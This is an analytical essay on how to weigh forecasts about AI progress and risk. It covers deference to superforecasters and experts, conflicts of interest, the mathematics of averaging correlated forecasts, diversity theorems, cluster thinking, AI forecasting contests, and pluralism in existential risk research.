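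A third reason to defer to someone is that they consistently make sound arguments, which can justify trusting their conclusions even when an outsider cannot follow every step. Larsen talked to a few superforecasters about AI and found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable. Their main arguments were outside views, such as that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity with extinction.

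Finally, Larsen would defer substantially to someone much more intelligent who was probably being honest. But Larsen saw no more reason to defer to superforecasters on the basis of intelligence than to anyone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American university entrance test.

Larsen's and Goldman's lists both include track record and argument, and selection in Larsen's list serves the same purpose as credentials in Goldman's. Larsen's list omits agreement and covers interests only through its requirement of honesty.

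A critic replied that many important questions about AI involve technology, regulation and the speed of adoption together. Nobody has a verified forecasting record across all three, so the lack of one counts against AI specialists too. The critic accepted that superforecasters' errors on benchmarks were a real reason to give more weight to the specialists who had done better, including Larsen. But how much more depends on which questions those specialists got right, and someone who can predict how quickly AI will master benchmarks may be little better at predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe.

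This exchange comes closest to a resolution because both sides accept the same evidence. Superforecasters deserve less weight than the better AI specialists on near-term technical progress, and neither group has a track record of forecasting catastrophe. Adoption falls between these two cases. Larsen doubted that superforecasters would have predicted AI companies' revenue well, but knew of no systematic forecasts by them to check. New forecasts could resolve that disagreement within a few years.

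**Is it circular to judge superforecasters by their arguments?** The critic objected that superforecasters disagree with Larsen about what good reasoning about AI looks like, so their failure to reason in Larsen's way cannot show that they are wrong. Larsen answered that one good reason to defer to people is that you can see that their arguments are correct, and that this reason did not apply here. Other reasons might still apply, and Larsen had addressed those separately. Larsen also denied having argued that detailed reasoning makes base rates obsolete. Larsen thought the issue was which base rate to use, and AI seemed to Larsen more like the arrival of a new species than like an ordinary technology.

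Larsen is right that this is not formally circular, since everyone has to assess arguments using their own judgement. But the critic has identified a real danger, because if a forecaster counts an argument as bad mainly because of its conclusion, no disagreement could show the forecaster to be wrong. The two sides disagree about whether to choose "new species" or "new technology", so Larsen cannot use that choice as neutral evidence of who reasons better. Mistakes about checkable facts, such as what current AI systems can do, would be better evidence, since both sides could recognise them.

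The dispute contains little evidence of that kind. A former Metaculus employee reported that superforecasters often knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them. But *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with in the 2022 tournament. Both reports are impressions from people with views of their own. Another participant in the dispute suggested a better test, which is to read the published reviews that 17 superforecasters wrote of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

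The critic thought that people put far too much weight on the argument that they should trust themselves if nobody is an expert. When no expert has earned much trust, one's own view may deserve slightly more weight than before, but the lack of an expert doesn't make it accurate. Everyone's inside view is weaker when answers are hard to verify, and the critic would rather combine several partly independent opinions than rely on one.

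This reply works against anyone who treats their own opinion as the default. Most readers would fail Larsen's four tests at least as badly as superforecasters do, because they have no record on AI and have not been selected for accuracy or had their arguments tested. The reply is weaker against Larsen, who can point to a better record on some AI questions. How much weight people should still give their own view is a separate question about combining sources.

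Larsen also argued that groups think better when their members defer less. If everyone adjusts to everyone else, few new ideas appear, errors spread, and people hold beliefs they understand less clearly than the person who first had them. The critic agreed about the danger but noted that a community also shapes its members' inside views by influencing which objections they look for. The critic preferred that people say which of their estimates come from their own reasoning and which come from others. That seems compatible with what Larsen wants, since a forecaster can publish both an independent impression and an adjusted estimate.

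The four grounds are good reasons to give superforecasters little weight on AI, but they do not support Larsen's conclusion that superforecasters deserve none. In Goldman's terms, an opinion gives a reader no reason to change their view only if the person giving it would be just as likely to hold it whether or not it was true. A poor record does not show that. Forecasters who always underestimate the pace of progress still provide information if they expect faster progress when progress really is faster, and a reader can correct for the underestimate.

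### What selection as a superforecaster shows

The best evidence that superforecasters have real skill comes from the IARPA tournament. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 geopolitical events over two years. They found that differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time, which would be unlikely if the leaders had merely been lucky. Organisers put the superforecasters into elite teams, so their later accuracy reflects teamwork as well as individual ability.

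A more famous claim is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret information. If true, it would be a strong reason to trust skilled generalists over specialists. The consultancy Arb Research examined the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022).

The number appeared in a *Washington Post* column in November 2013. Later writers usually supported it with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. The study compared forecasts on 139 questions from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the tournament, with those from the intelligence community's internal prediction market. On a version of the Brier score, the project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market 0.23, so the project's error was about 35% smaller.

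However, the project's entry combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters, so the comparison was not between superforecasters and analysts. An algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The researchers also chose this algorithm after seeing the results, although several others did nearly as well.

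The analysts traded on a market with few participants, and such markets tend to be less accurate than a good algorithm for combining forecasts. When the project's forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb concluded that part of the 35% difference came from how each side combined its forecasts.

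Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters commercially, accepted much of this. They wrote that no data existed on whether any individual superforecaster had been more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. As indirect evidence, they reported that in the following year a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the winning algorithm. This suggests that superforecasters might have beaten the analysts on equal terms, but the comparison combines results from different years and different sets of questions.

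Even if the generalists had beaten the analysts fairly, that would not have shown that generalists beat specialists, because nobody knows how many of the analysts were forecasting in their own field. One commenter on Arb's review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble during a break.

Other comparisons found smaller differences between forecasters and experts. In what Arb considered the best study, skilled forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of related work, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. Arb also corrected a common misconception about Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. The "dilettantes" who matched its specialists were themselves experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area,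 and both groups did far better than undergraduates.

Selection as a superforecaster therefore shows skill at short-range questions, mostly about world affairs, and a willingness to practise, but not an advantage over specialists in a technical field. Arb thought, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could bring significant gains in complex areas such as machine learning, and suggested recruiting machine-learning specialists who like forecasting. Relying on such people would avoid much of the dispute that Larsen began.

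### Interests on every side

Staff at AI companies know the most about unreleased systems, but their employers gain when investors expect rapid progress. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' predictions of imminent human-level AI as marketing that helps justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, interviewed in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), called the companies' position "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

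Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that AI experts without ties to big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and so has a public position to defend.

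Those early warnings are good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but they do not remove the bias. People who expected AI to become powerful soon were more likely to found AI companies than people who thought it was a century away, so the leaders agree with one another partly because of who chose the job. Alexander's evidence also concerns danger, and it leaves open whether commercial interests make the forecast dates too early.

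Companies also have an interest in playing down danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that an industry facing regulation gains by casting doubt on risks, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. It found that one article on AI policy did not disclose the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* raises a similar concern about safety staff who hold shares in the company whose models they assess.

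Commercial interest can explain both a company's warnings about its product and its reassurances, so pointing to it gives a novice no reason to doubt one more than the other. To help the novice, someone alleging bias needs to specify which way the interest pushes a particular forecast. For example, the need to attract investment should make predicted dates too early. Todd found that AI company leaders had indeed been too optimistic, but only a little. Readers who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

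Few people become AI safety researchers if they consider a disaster impossible, so the field mostly attracts people who are already worried. Safety researchers' funding and standing also depend on others taking the danger seriously. Former AI company staff have inside knowledge and no longer draw a salary from the company. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that several of them warned the New York City Council about losing control of AI. But those who leave and then testify are probably more worried than those who stay.

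Outside sceptics may have no money at stake, but they can have reputations to protect. A professor who has called AI overhyped for ten years would find it embarrassing to announce that it is about to replace most researchers. Forecasters who compete on accuracy can understate the risk of extinction without hurting their scores. As *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable* notes, questions about extinction never resolve, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

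Organisers can also introduce bias through their choice of whom to invite. The same post warns that one study, which produced an estimate of 0.12%, deliberately recruited forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction and experts who were worried about it. This was a sensible way to find out why they disagreed. In FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics were typically unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real-world demonstrations would change their minds. But it would be a mistake to treat the gap between these two groups as the gap between superforecasters and experts in general.

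Choosing neutral judges is also difficult. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after reporters found close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Universities have ties to industry too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers and found that industry-funded work was more insular in its citations, so agreement within that work may be less independent than it looks.

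Disclosure statements may not reveal an expert's ties to industry. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of prominent papers had discernible industry ties, but only one in five disclosed any. The study did not establish whether the ties changed what researchers studied or whether companies supported people who already shared their priorities.

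Every group has some stake, so an outsider will rarely find the unbiased rival that Goldman's rule about interests requires. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more useful. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, reported that AI progress in 2025 was slower than in their own scenario, even though the opposite conclusion would have been better for their reputations. For the same reason, a sceptic who reports faster progress than expected and a company that admits a commercially damaging weakness in its own model both deserve extra credence.

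## When do several methods or viewpoints beat one good source?

If every source on AI has some bias or interest, a forecaster may do better by combining several, because their errors can cancel. But adding worse sources to a good one can make a forecast less accurate. Whether combining helps depends on how accurate the sources are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### What averaging guarantees

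Suppose three people forecast that an AI system will score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, and it then scores 70. Their average forecast is 60, which has a squared error of 100. The individual forecasts have squared errors of 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. Using the average forecast therefore gives a much smaller squared error than picking one of the three forecasts at random would give on average.

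Something similar holds for any set of forecasts. Let *x* be one person's forecast, *m* the average of all the forecasts, and *t* the true outcome. Since *x* − *t* equals (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), squaring it gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

Now average each term over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because *m* − *t* is the same for everyone and the differences between the forecasts and their own average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

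(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the forecasts. In the example, the spread is the average of 400, 0 and 400, which is 266.7, and 366.7 − 266.7 = 100. The spread cannot be negative, so by this measure averaging never does worse than picking a forecaster at random does on average. This also holds for averaging probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error too. Averaging is only one of several rules for pooling probabilities.

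The average does not always beat the best forecaster. In the example, it missed by 10 points, as did the people who said 60 and 80. If the system had scored 80, the average would have missed by 20 points and the person who said 80 would have been exactly right. Averaging is therefore most useful to someone who cannot tell in advance who the best forecaster is.

More disagreement improves the average forecast only if it adds more to the spread than to the average individual error. If the lowest forecast had been 10 instead of 40, the spread would have risen from 266.7 to 866.7. But the average individual error would have risen more, to 1,266.7, and the average forecast would have missed by 20 points instead of 10.

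Averaging forecasts helps most when they fall on both sides of the truth, or "bracket" it. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains the benefit of averaging in these terms, since forecasts with independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth. If the true score is 70, forecasts of 60 and 80 bracket it, and their average is exactly right. Forecasts of 40 and 60 are both too low, and their average misses by 20, which is no better than the average of their separate misses.

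### Why extra experts add so little

To decide in advance how many sources to consult, a forecaster needs to know how closely their errors are related. Errors with a correlation of 0 have no tendency to go together, while errors with a correlation of 1 rise and fall in step. Suppose that *n* sources are unbiased and equally accurate, that each has errors with standard deviation *s*, and that every pair of sources has correlation *r*. The variance of their average contains *n* individual variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of *rs*², all divided by *n*²:

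[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

As the number of sources grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same. If experts' benchmark forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6, adding experts soon stops helping much:

| Sources averaged | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 expert | 100 |
| 2 experts | 80 |
| 5 experts | 68 |
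| 10 experts | 64 |
| 100 experts | 60.4 |
| 2 independent methods, each as accurate as one expert | 50 |

Adding more of these experts never brings the error below 60, but two independent methods bring it down to 50. The correlation of 0.6 is only illustrative, but AI researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems probably make many of the same errors.

The same reasoning shows when a forecaster with one good source should add a worse one. If the good source's errors have standard deviation *a*, the other's have *b*, and the correlation between them is *r*, the variance of the simple average's error is (*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*)/4. Averaging therefore helps when *b*² + 2*rab* is less than 3*a*². If *a* is 10 and the errors are uncorrelated, *b* must be below about 17.3. The limit falls to 12.3 with a correlation of 0.6, and to 10.5 with a correlation of 0.9. So a much less accurate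 source can still help, but only if its errors are largely different from the good source's.

All of this assumes that the sources are unbiased. If every source is on average 10 points too low, their average will be too, which adds 100 to its expected squared error however many sources there are. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes an audience whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 metres, fairly close to the true 324. Its average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when there were 134. Stafford suspects that people counted the famous emperors they could remember. Someone in the audience probably knew roughly the right number, but the others' low guesses outweighed it.

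The AI experts who underestimated progress on hard programming problems in late 2025 may have shared a bias. Asking more people with the same expectations would not have helped. A forecaster would do better to add sources that tend to err in the opposite direction. For example, company leaders have tended to predict AI progress slightly too early and superforecasters too late, so averaging their forecasts could cancel out some of each group's bias.

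### Can diversity beat ability?

A group's average estimate beats that of a typical member. Hong and Page (2004) went further in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, arguing that a group picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers can outperform a group of the pool's best.

Their evidence began with a simulation that placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. The problem solvers were simple programs that searched for high values using three step lengths each, such as 1, 4 and 11. A program with those steps checked the point 1 place ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then did the same for 4 and 11 places ahead, and repeated this until no step led to a higher value. In a group, each program started where the previous one had stopped, and the group finished when no member could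 find a higher value.

When steps could be up to 20 places long, there were 6,840 possible programs. Groups of the ten best programs reached an average value of 93.52, while groups of ten random programs reached 96.08. The best programs resembled one another, so they tended to get stuck at the same points. The random programs' advantage was smaller with groups of twenty and steps of up to 12 places, where they averaged 94.72 and the best programs averaged 93.78.

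The programs differed little in ability. In one run with steps of up to 12 places, the best program scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. A diverse group therefore only had to make up for a small difference in ability, whereas people's skill at forecasting AI may vary much more.

Hong and Page then proved a theorem with four main assumptions:

- Every problem solver ends up with a solution at least as good as the one it started from.
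- No problem solver always finds the best solution.
- Wherever one problem solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can find an improvement.
- One problem solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will almost certainly include every kind of problem solver and so always reach the best solution. It will do better than a group made up of only the best members of a far larger group, because those members will all be copies of the single best problem solver and will sometimes get stuck, just as it does.

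In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. One objection is that the theorem is false as stated, because Hong and Page's formal version of the third assumption requires only that another problem solver move to a different solution, which might be no better. Thompson gave an example with four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3, in which the problem solvers can move back and forth between the two solutions worth 2 and never reach the best. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the theorem.

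Thompson considers the repaired theorem trivial. Suppose there are six kinds of problem solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six kinds. Ten thousand throws will include the best kind more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" will be fifty copies of it. Unsurprisingly, the group with all six kinds beats the fifty copies, since it contains the best kind and five others. The theorem also doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant.

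Hong and Page partly anticipated the complaint about copies. They explain in their paper that the best problem solvers are identical only because the published proof uses a simplified, finite model, and that in a more general version they are similar but not identical. This makes the theorem less artificial, but it does not show how large a real group would have to be, or how similar its best members would have to be, before a random group would do better.

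Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing programs' step lengths position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

That result may reflect the measure more than diversity itself. A program with steps of 10, 6 and 17 counts as completely different from one with steps of 17, 10 and 6, although both try the same three steps. In the two groups whose members Thompson's article lists, the ten best programs used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, while the ten random programs used 19. A group gets stuck only where none of its members' steps leads to a higher value, so the random group plausibly succeeded because it had almost twice as many different steps. If so, random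 selection worked because it produced a useful kind of diversity.

This defends one interpretation of the simulation but does not show that diversity generally matters more than ability. As Thompson pointed out, a single program that checked every point would do at least as well as any team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

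The result is even harder to apply to forecasting. The programs could check immediately whether a new point had a higher value, but forecasters who hear a new date for the arrival of AGI cannot check whether it is closer to the truth. A group might therefore include someone with the right answer and never recognise it. Hong and Page's argument fits better when people can recognise an improvement once someone points it out, such as a correction to a model or a piece of overlooked evidence. Moral and political arguments for diversity do not depend on whether the theorem is true.

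### When different methods give the same answer

Philosophers call a conclusion robust when several methods with different weaknesses support it. An extrapolation can fail because the trend changes, a survey because its respondents share an assumption, and a market because traders have little reason to correct prices for distant events. If all three point to AI replacing the best researchers before 2030, no one of these weaknesses can explain all three results, and several errors in the same direction would have to occur for the conclusion to be wrong.

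This argument fails if the methods share data or assumptions. Suppose two methods are as reliable as the experts in the earlier example, so each has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the methods are independent, their agreement likewise raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that both methods use the same estimate of how fast AI is improving, and that there is a 30% chance that this estimate is faulty in a way that makes both support the claim whether or not it is true. The probability that both support it is then

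0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.748 if the claim is true, and

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.412 if it is false.

The first number is only about 1.8 times the second, so the reader should raise their estimate to 64%. One of these methods alone would have raised it to 60%, so the other adds little.

Two of the AI Futures Project's dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, February 2027 and late 2027, come from different methods, but both depend heavily on recent data about Anthropic. If progress there is unusual, or if the company's figures overstate how much work AI does unsupervised, both dates could be too early. A forecaster can look for such dependence by listing each method's inputs, changing one that several methods share, and seeing how many results change.

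The conclusion shared by several methods is often vaguer than the answer any one of them gives. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was for an event more demanding than AI being able to do most research. Together with the AI Futures Project's dates, it supports the view that AI will probably be able to do most research before 2050, but it lends little support to 2027 in particular.

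### Cluster thinking and sequence thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "robustness" in a related sense in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He calls a view robust if it would probably stay the same as the person holding it gained more information, perspectives or intelligence. If methods with different weaknesses agree on a view, that is one reason to expect it to be robust in this sense.

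Karnofsky contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. Sequence thinking uses one model, breaking the decision into key questions, taking the best guess on each, and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions by how robust each perspective is, so a very uncertain perspective gets little influence, however extreme its conclusion.

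Karnofsky illustrates the difference with a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children, and Charity B does research that might eventually help people colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar and then adjusts for uncertainty, cutting A's estimate by 50% twice and B's by a successive 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%. This leaves a quarter of A's original figure and one eight-thousandth of B's. B still comes out ahead if its original figure was more than 2,000 times A's, which is possible when the benefits include everyone who might ever live in space.

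A cluster thinker does the same calculations but treats B's huge figure as a single, uncertain point in B's favour. The cluster thinker chooses A because its calculation is more reliable, it is better organised, experts favour it, and similar charities have a good record.

One of Karnofsky's main arguments is that a single bad estimate can ruin a sequence of estimates. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten conditions for cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them) to be worthwhile, and put each at 50–80%. If just one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, his final answer is far too high. Hickman's estimate of 1.7% for an AI catastrophe is similarly fragile, since changing one factor from 0.10 to 0.50 would raise it to 8.7%.

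Karnofsky also argues that successful prediction systems tend to combine several models and limit the influence of any one of them, as Tetlock's foxes did in their heads. His argument relies on cluster thinking's resemblance to these systems, since the essay includes no measurements of how cluster thinkers and sequence thinkers perform on the same questions.

The argument needs some care when applied to AI forecasts, because Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not more accurate beliefs. Someone can choose Charity A without deciding how likely space colonisation is, but a forecaster has to give a number. Cluster thinking also tends to involve "regression to normality", Karnofsky's term for demanding more robust support for stranger conclusions. That would have protected a forecaster from many bad predictions about new technology, but it could also have led them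 to underestimate recent AI progress.

Karnofsky accepts that sequence thinking has advantages. Its assumptions are visible, so other people can criticise them. It can produce ideas that go against conventional wisdom and lead to an understanding deep enough to predict well in radically unfamiliar situations. Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, and generally investigates a question with it before deciding with cluster thinking. An AI forecaster could build a detailed model and then treat its date as one estimate among several. The model's date should get most of the weight only if people had tested its inputs so thoroughly that further work was unlikely to change the answer.

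### Small crowds with good records

A forecaster can also average the forecasts of a few people with good records, instead of relying on one person or consulting everyone. A few may be enough. If forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, the correlation formula implies that averaging *n* of them achieves 1 − 1/*n* of the reduction in variance that an unlimited number would. Averaging five people therefore provides 80% of the possible reduction, whatever the correlation between their errors. Adding more people can provide only the remaining 20%, and may make the average worse if they are less accurate than the first five.

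In four studies, Mannes, Soll and Larrick's *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) found that well-chosen groups of three to six experts beat their own best member, and often beat much larger crowds. The same researchers later analysed 90 existing data sets and found that averaging the estimates of five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate results in a wide range of settings. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the business school of two of the researchers, recommends such a "select crowd" only as an option that may be more effective in certain settings.

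The most accurate individuals do not always make the best group. In the benchmark example, the people who forecast 60 and 80 were equally accurate. Removing the forecast of 60 would leave the average at 60, while removing the forecast of 80 would lower it to 50 and double the error. The person who said 80 contributed more because their forecast offset the others' errors.

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* tests weighting people by their contribution to the group. In forecasts of almost 200 current events by 1,233 judges, giving weight only to those who had made a positive contribution worked better than taking a simple average or weighting people by their individual accuracy. The researchers found the same result with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

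Weighting or choosing forecasters by their records requires enough past forecasts to separate skill from luck. Huang, Broomell and Golman point out in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that nobody can know forecasters' accuracy and correlations exactly, so no weighted average is guaranteed to beat the simple one. If the records are short, weights based on them may mostly add noise. A forecaster choosing five AI specialists based on four or five resolved questions would face this risk.

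### A contest between AI forecasters

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, which makes it easier to compare groups of different sizes. In its FutureEval contests, Metaculus compares AI forecasting programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters whom it selects for their track records on the site. The questions cover subjects such as politics, business and technology.

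Metaculus chose the main bot team in the spring 2026 contest by ranking the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer and taking the ten best. It then compared this team with the professionals on 99 other questions. Because the questions were separate, bots that had ranked highly through luck would not be expected to stay lucky in the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

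A bot team's score on such a question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the team gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored an average of −0.26 against professional forecasters, a difference that was far from statistically significant. All 274 bots together scored −12.08. If the professionals had given the actual outcome a probability of 80%, a score of −0.26 would mean that the bots gave it 79.8%, and −12.08 would mean about 71%. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the team of ten.

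The spring results followed a similar pattern. The top bot scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 members. The differences among the smallest teams were too noisy to show whether two, four or ten bots worked best.

Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the added bots. These bots may also have added little diversity, since more than 60 of the 173 bots in the spring contest were Metaculus's own, which generally used the same prompt with different language models. If many members of a large team share a weakness, the median forecast will share it.

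The contest is strong evidence for selecting forecasters by skill, but weaker evidence about combining different kinds of method, because nearly all entrants were language models that searched for news and then gave a probability. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page comes closer to testing whether using several methods helps. It reports that winning bots used an average of about 1.7 distinct research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. This is only a correlation, and people who build better bots may also be more willing to pay for extra sources. The questions also resolved within months, so the results may not apply to long-range forecasts.

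*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of combining different sources. It compares an AI system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment company, with prediction market prices on 1,610 questions. The system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market's, but the two combined were more accurate than the market alone. The correlation formula predicts this result when a slightly worse source makes different errors.

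Their system itself combines forecasts from several AI agents that research a question separately. A simple average of these forecasts was hard to beat. When the team asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final probability, the result was substantially less accurate because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The team got better results when a model identified where the agents disagreed and searched for facts that could settle the disagreement.

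AI forecasters may be less independent of markets than they appear. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has established whether the top-ranked AI systems make their own forecasts or mostly reuse market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. A system that copied the market would be no use as a second source, since averaging a price with itself leaves it unchanged. The improvement Alur and colleagues found is therefore evidence that their system added some information of its own.

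## Should a research field deliberately seek diverse approaches?

A forecaster can combine only the approaches that someone has developed. If everyone in a field shares the same assumptions, the average of their estimates still depends on those assumptions. Researchers in existential risk studies have argued most openly about whether a field should deliberately seek diverse approaches. They study how humanity could go extinct or suffer a comparable permanent loss, and AI is one of the main threats they consider.

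### The complaint about a dominant approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that one set of ideas had dominated the field from its beginnings. Both were insiders, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They called these ideas the "techno-utopian approach" and identified three beliefs at its core:

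- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human biology, such as far longer lives or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, no matter who has it or when.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the long-run future.

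Together, these beliefs make the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future the main thing to avoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early papers helped found the field, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. His definition would include a future in which people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, so a researcher can use parts of it without holding all three beliefs.

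Estimates of existential risk depend on how it is defined. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to human extinction this century and a further 10% chance to permanent technological stagnation. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 15% on Bostrom's definition, but someone with the same beliefs who counts only extinction would report 5%. Journalists have repeatedly confused the two, reporting Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

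Cremer and Kemp also think the field's models leave out too much. Climate scientists assess risk by combining a hazard with people's exposure, vulnerability and response to it. Existential risk researchers have tended to list hazards and ask whether each one could kill everyone. This approach favours speculative threats such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, because nobody can yet rule out the speculative mechanisms. Forecasters have much more data on AI than they had in 2021 but still have none on human extinction.

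Another common assumption is that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks that advanced AI, if built, would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but that there is a 30% chance that governments will stop companies from building it. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 20% = 14%. Someone who assumes the technology will be built would say 20%, and most of the field could share this error.

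Cremer and Kemp think such errors are more likely because the field is small and its members are similar. Most researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of the money came from a few people who had made fortunes in technology. One funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI, and over $14 million to Cremer's institute. The 2024 edition of *Democratising Risk* adds that the approach aligns with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

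This is evidence that researchers could share a bias, but it does not show the bias's size or direction. Cremer and Kemp did not compare the estimates of people with different funders or beliefs. Like-minded people can also be right. Some specialists in AI risk, for example, have forecast AI's abilities well, although that is weak evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

Cremer and Kemp base their claim that diversity would improve accuracy on Hong and Page's work and on the political theorist Hélène Landemore's extension of it. They conclude that gains from diversity outweigh gains from improving individual accuracy. Hong and Page's result is too weak to support that conclusion, because it assumes that people can recognise a better answer when they see one.

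Some of their proposals would mainly change how researchers work. They want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, and study the probability of extinction separately from whether and why extinction would be bad. They also want the field to recruit people with different values and beliefs, and to have deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens judge its policy recommendations. In support, they point out that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, and that citizens who deliberate about climate change often become more willing to act. This evidence is about how well societies make decisions, so it does not show that citizens' assemblies would forecast well.

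### The 2023 statement

In May 2023, researchers from several institutions attended a workshop on pluralism held by the Oxford and Cambridge centres. Afterwards, Futerman, Beard and colleagues (2023) declared in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field lacked the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed. The 18 signatories, not all of whom endorsed every point, included senior researchers from both centres and the directors of related centres at Stanford and Heidelberg. One signatory, Anders Sandberg, had written with Bostrom, so the call did not come only from opponents of the dominant approach.

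The signatories gave four reasons for seeking diversity. Evidence about existential risk is so sparse that nobody can make a decisive case for a single approach, so the field should hedge by pursuing several. People who disagree can also make discoveries together that none of them would have made alone. Reducing the risks takes political action, which broad coalitions make easier. Nobody can be certain which ethical views are best, so the field should hear and empower people with a variety of them.

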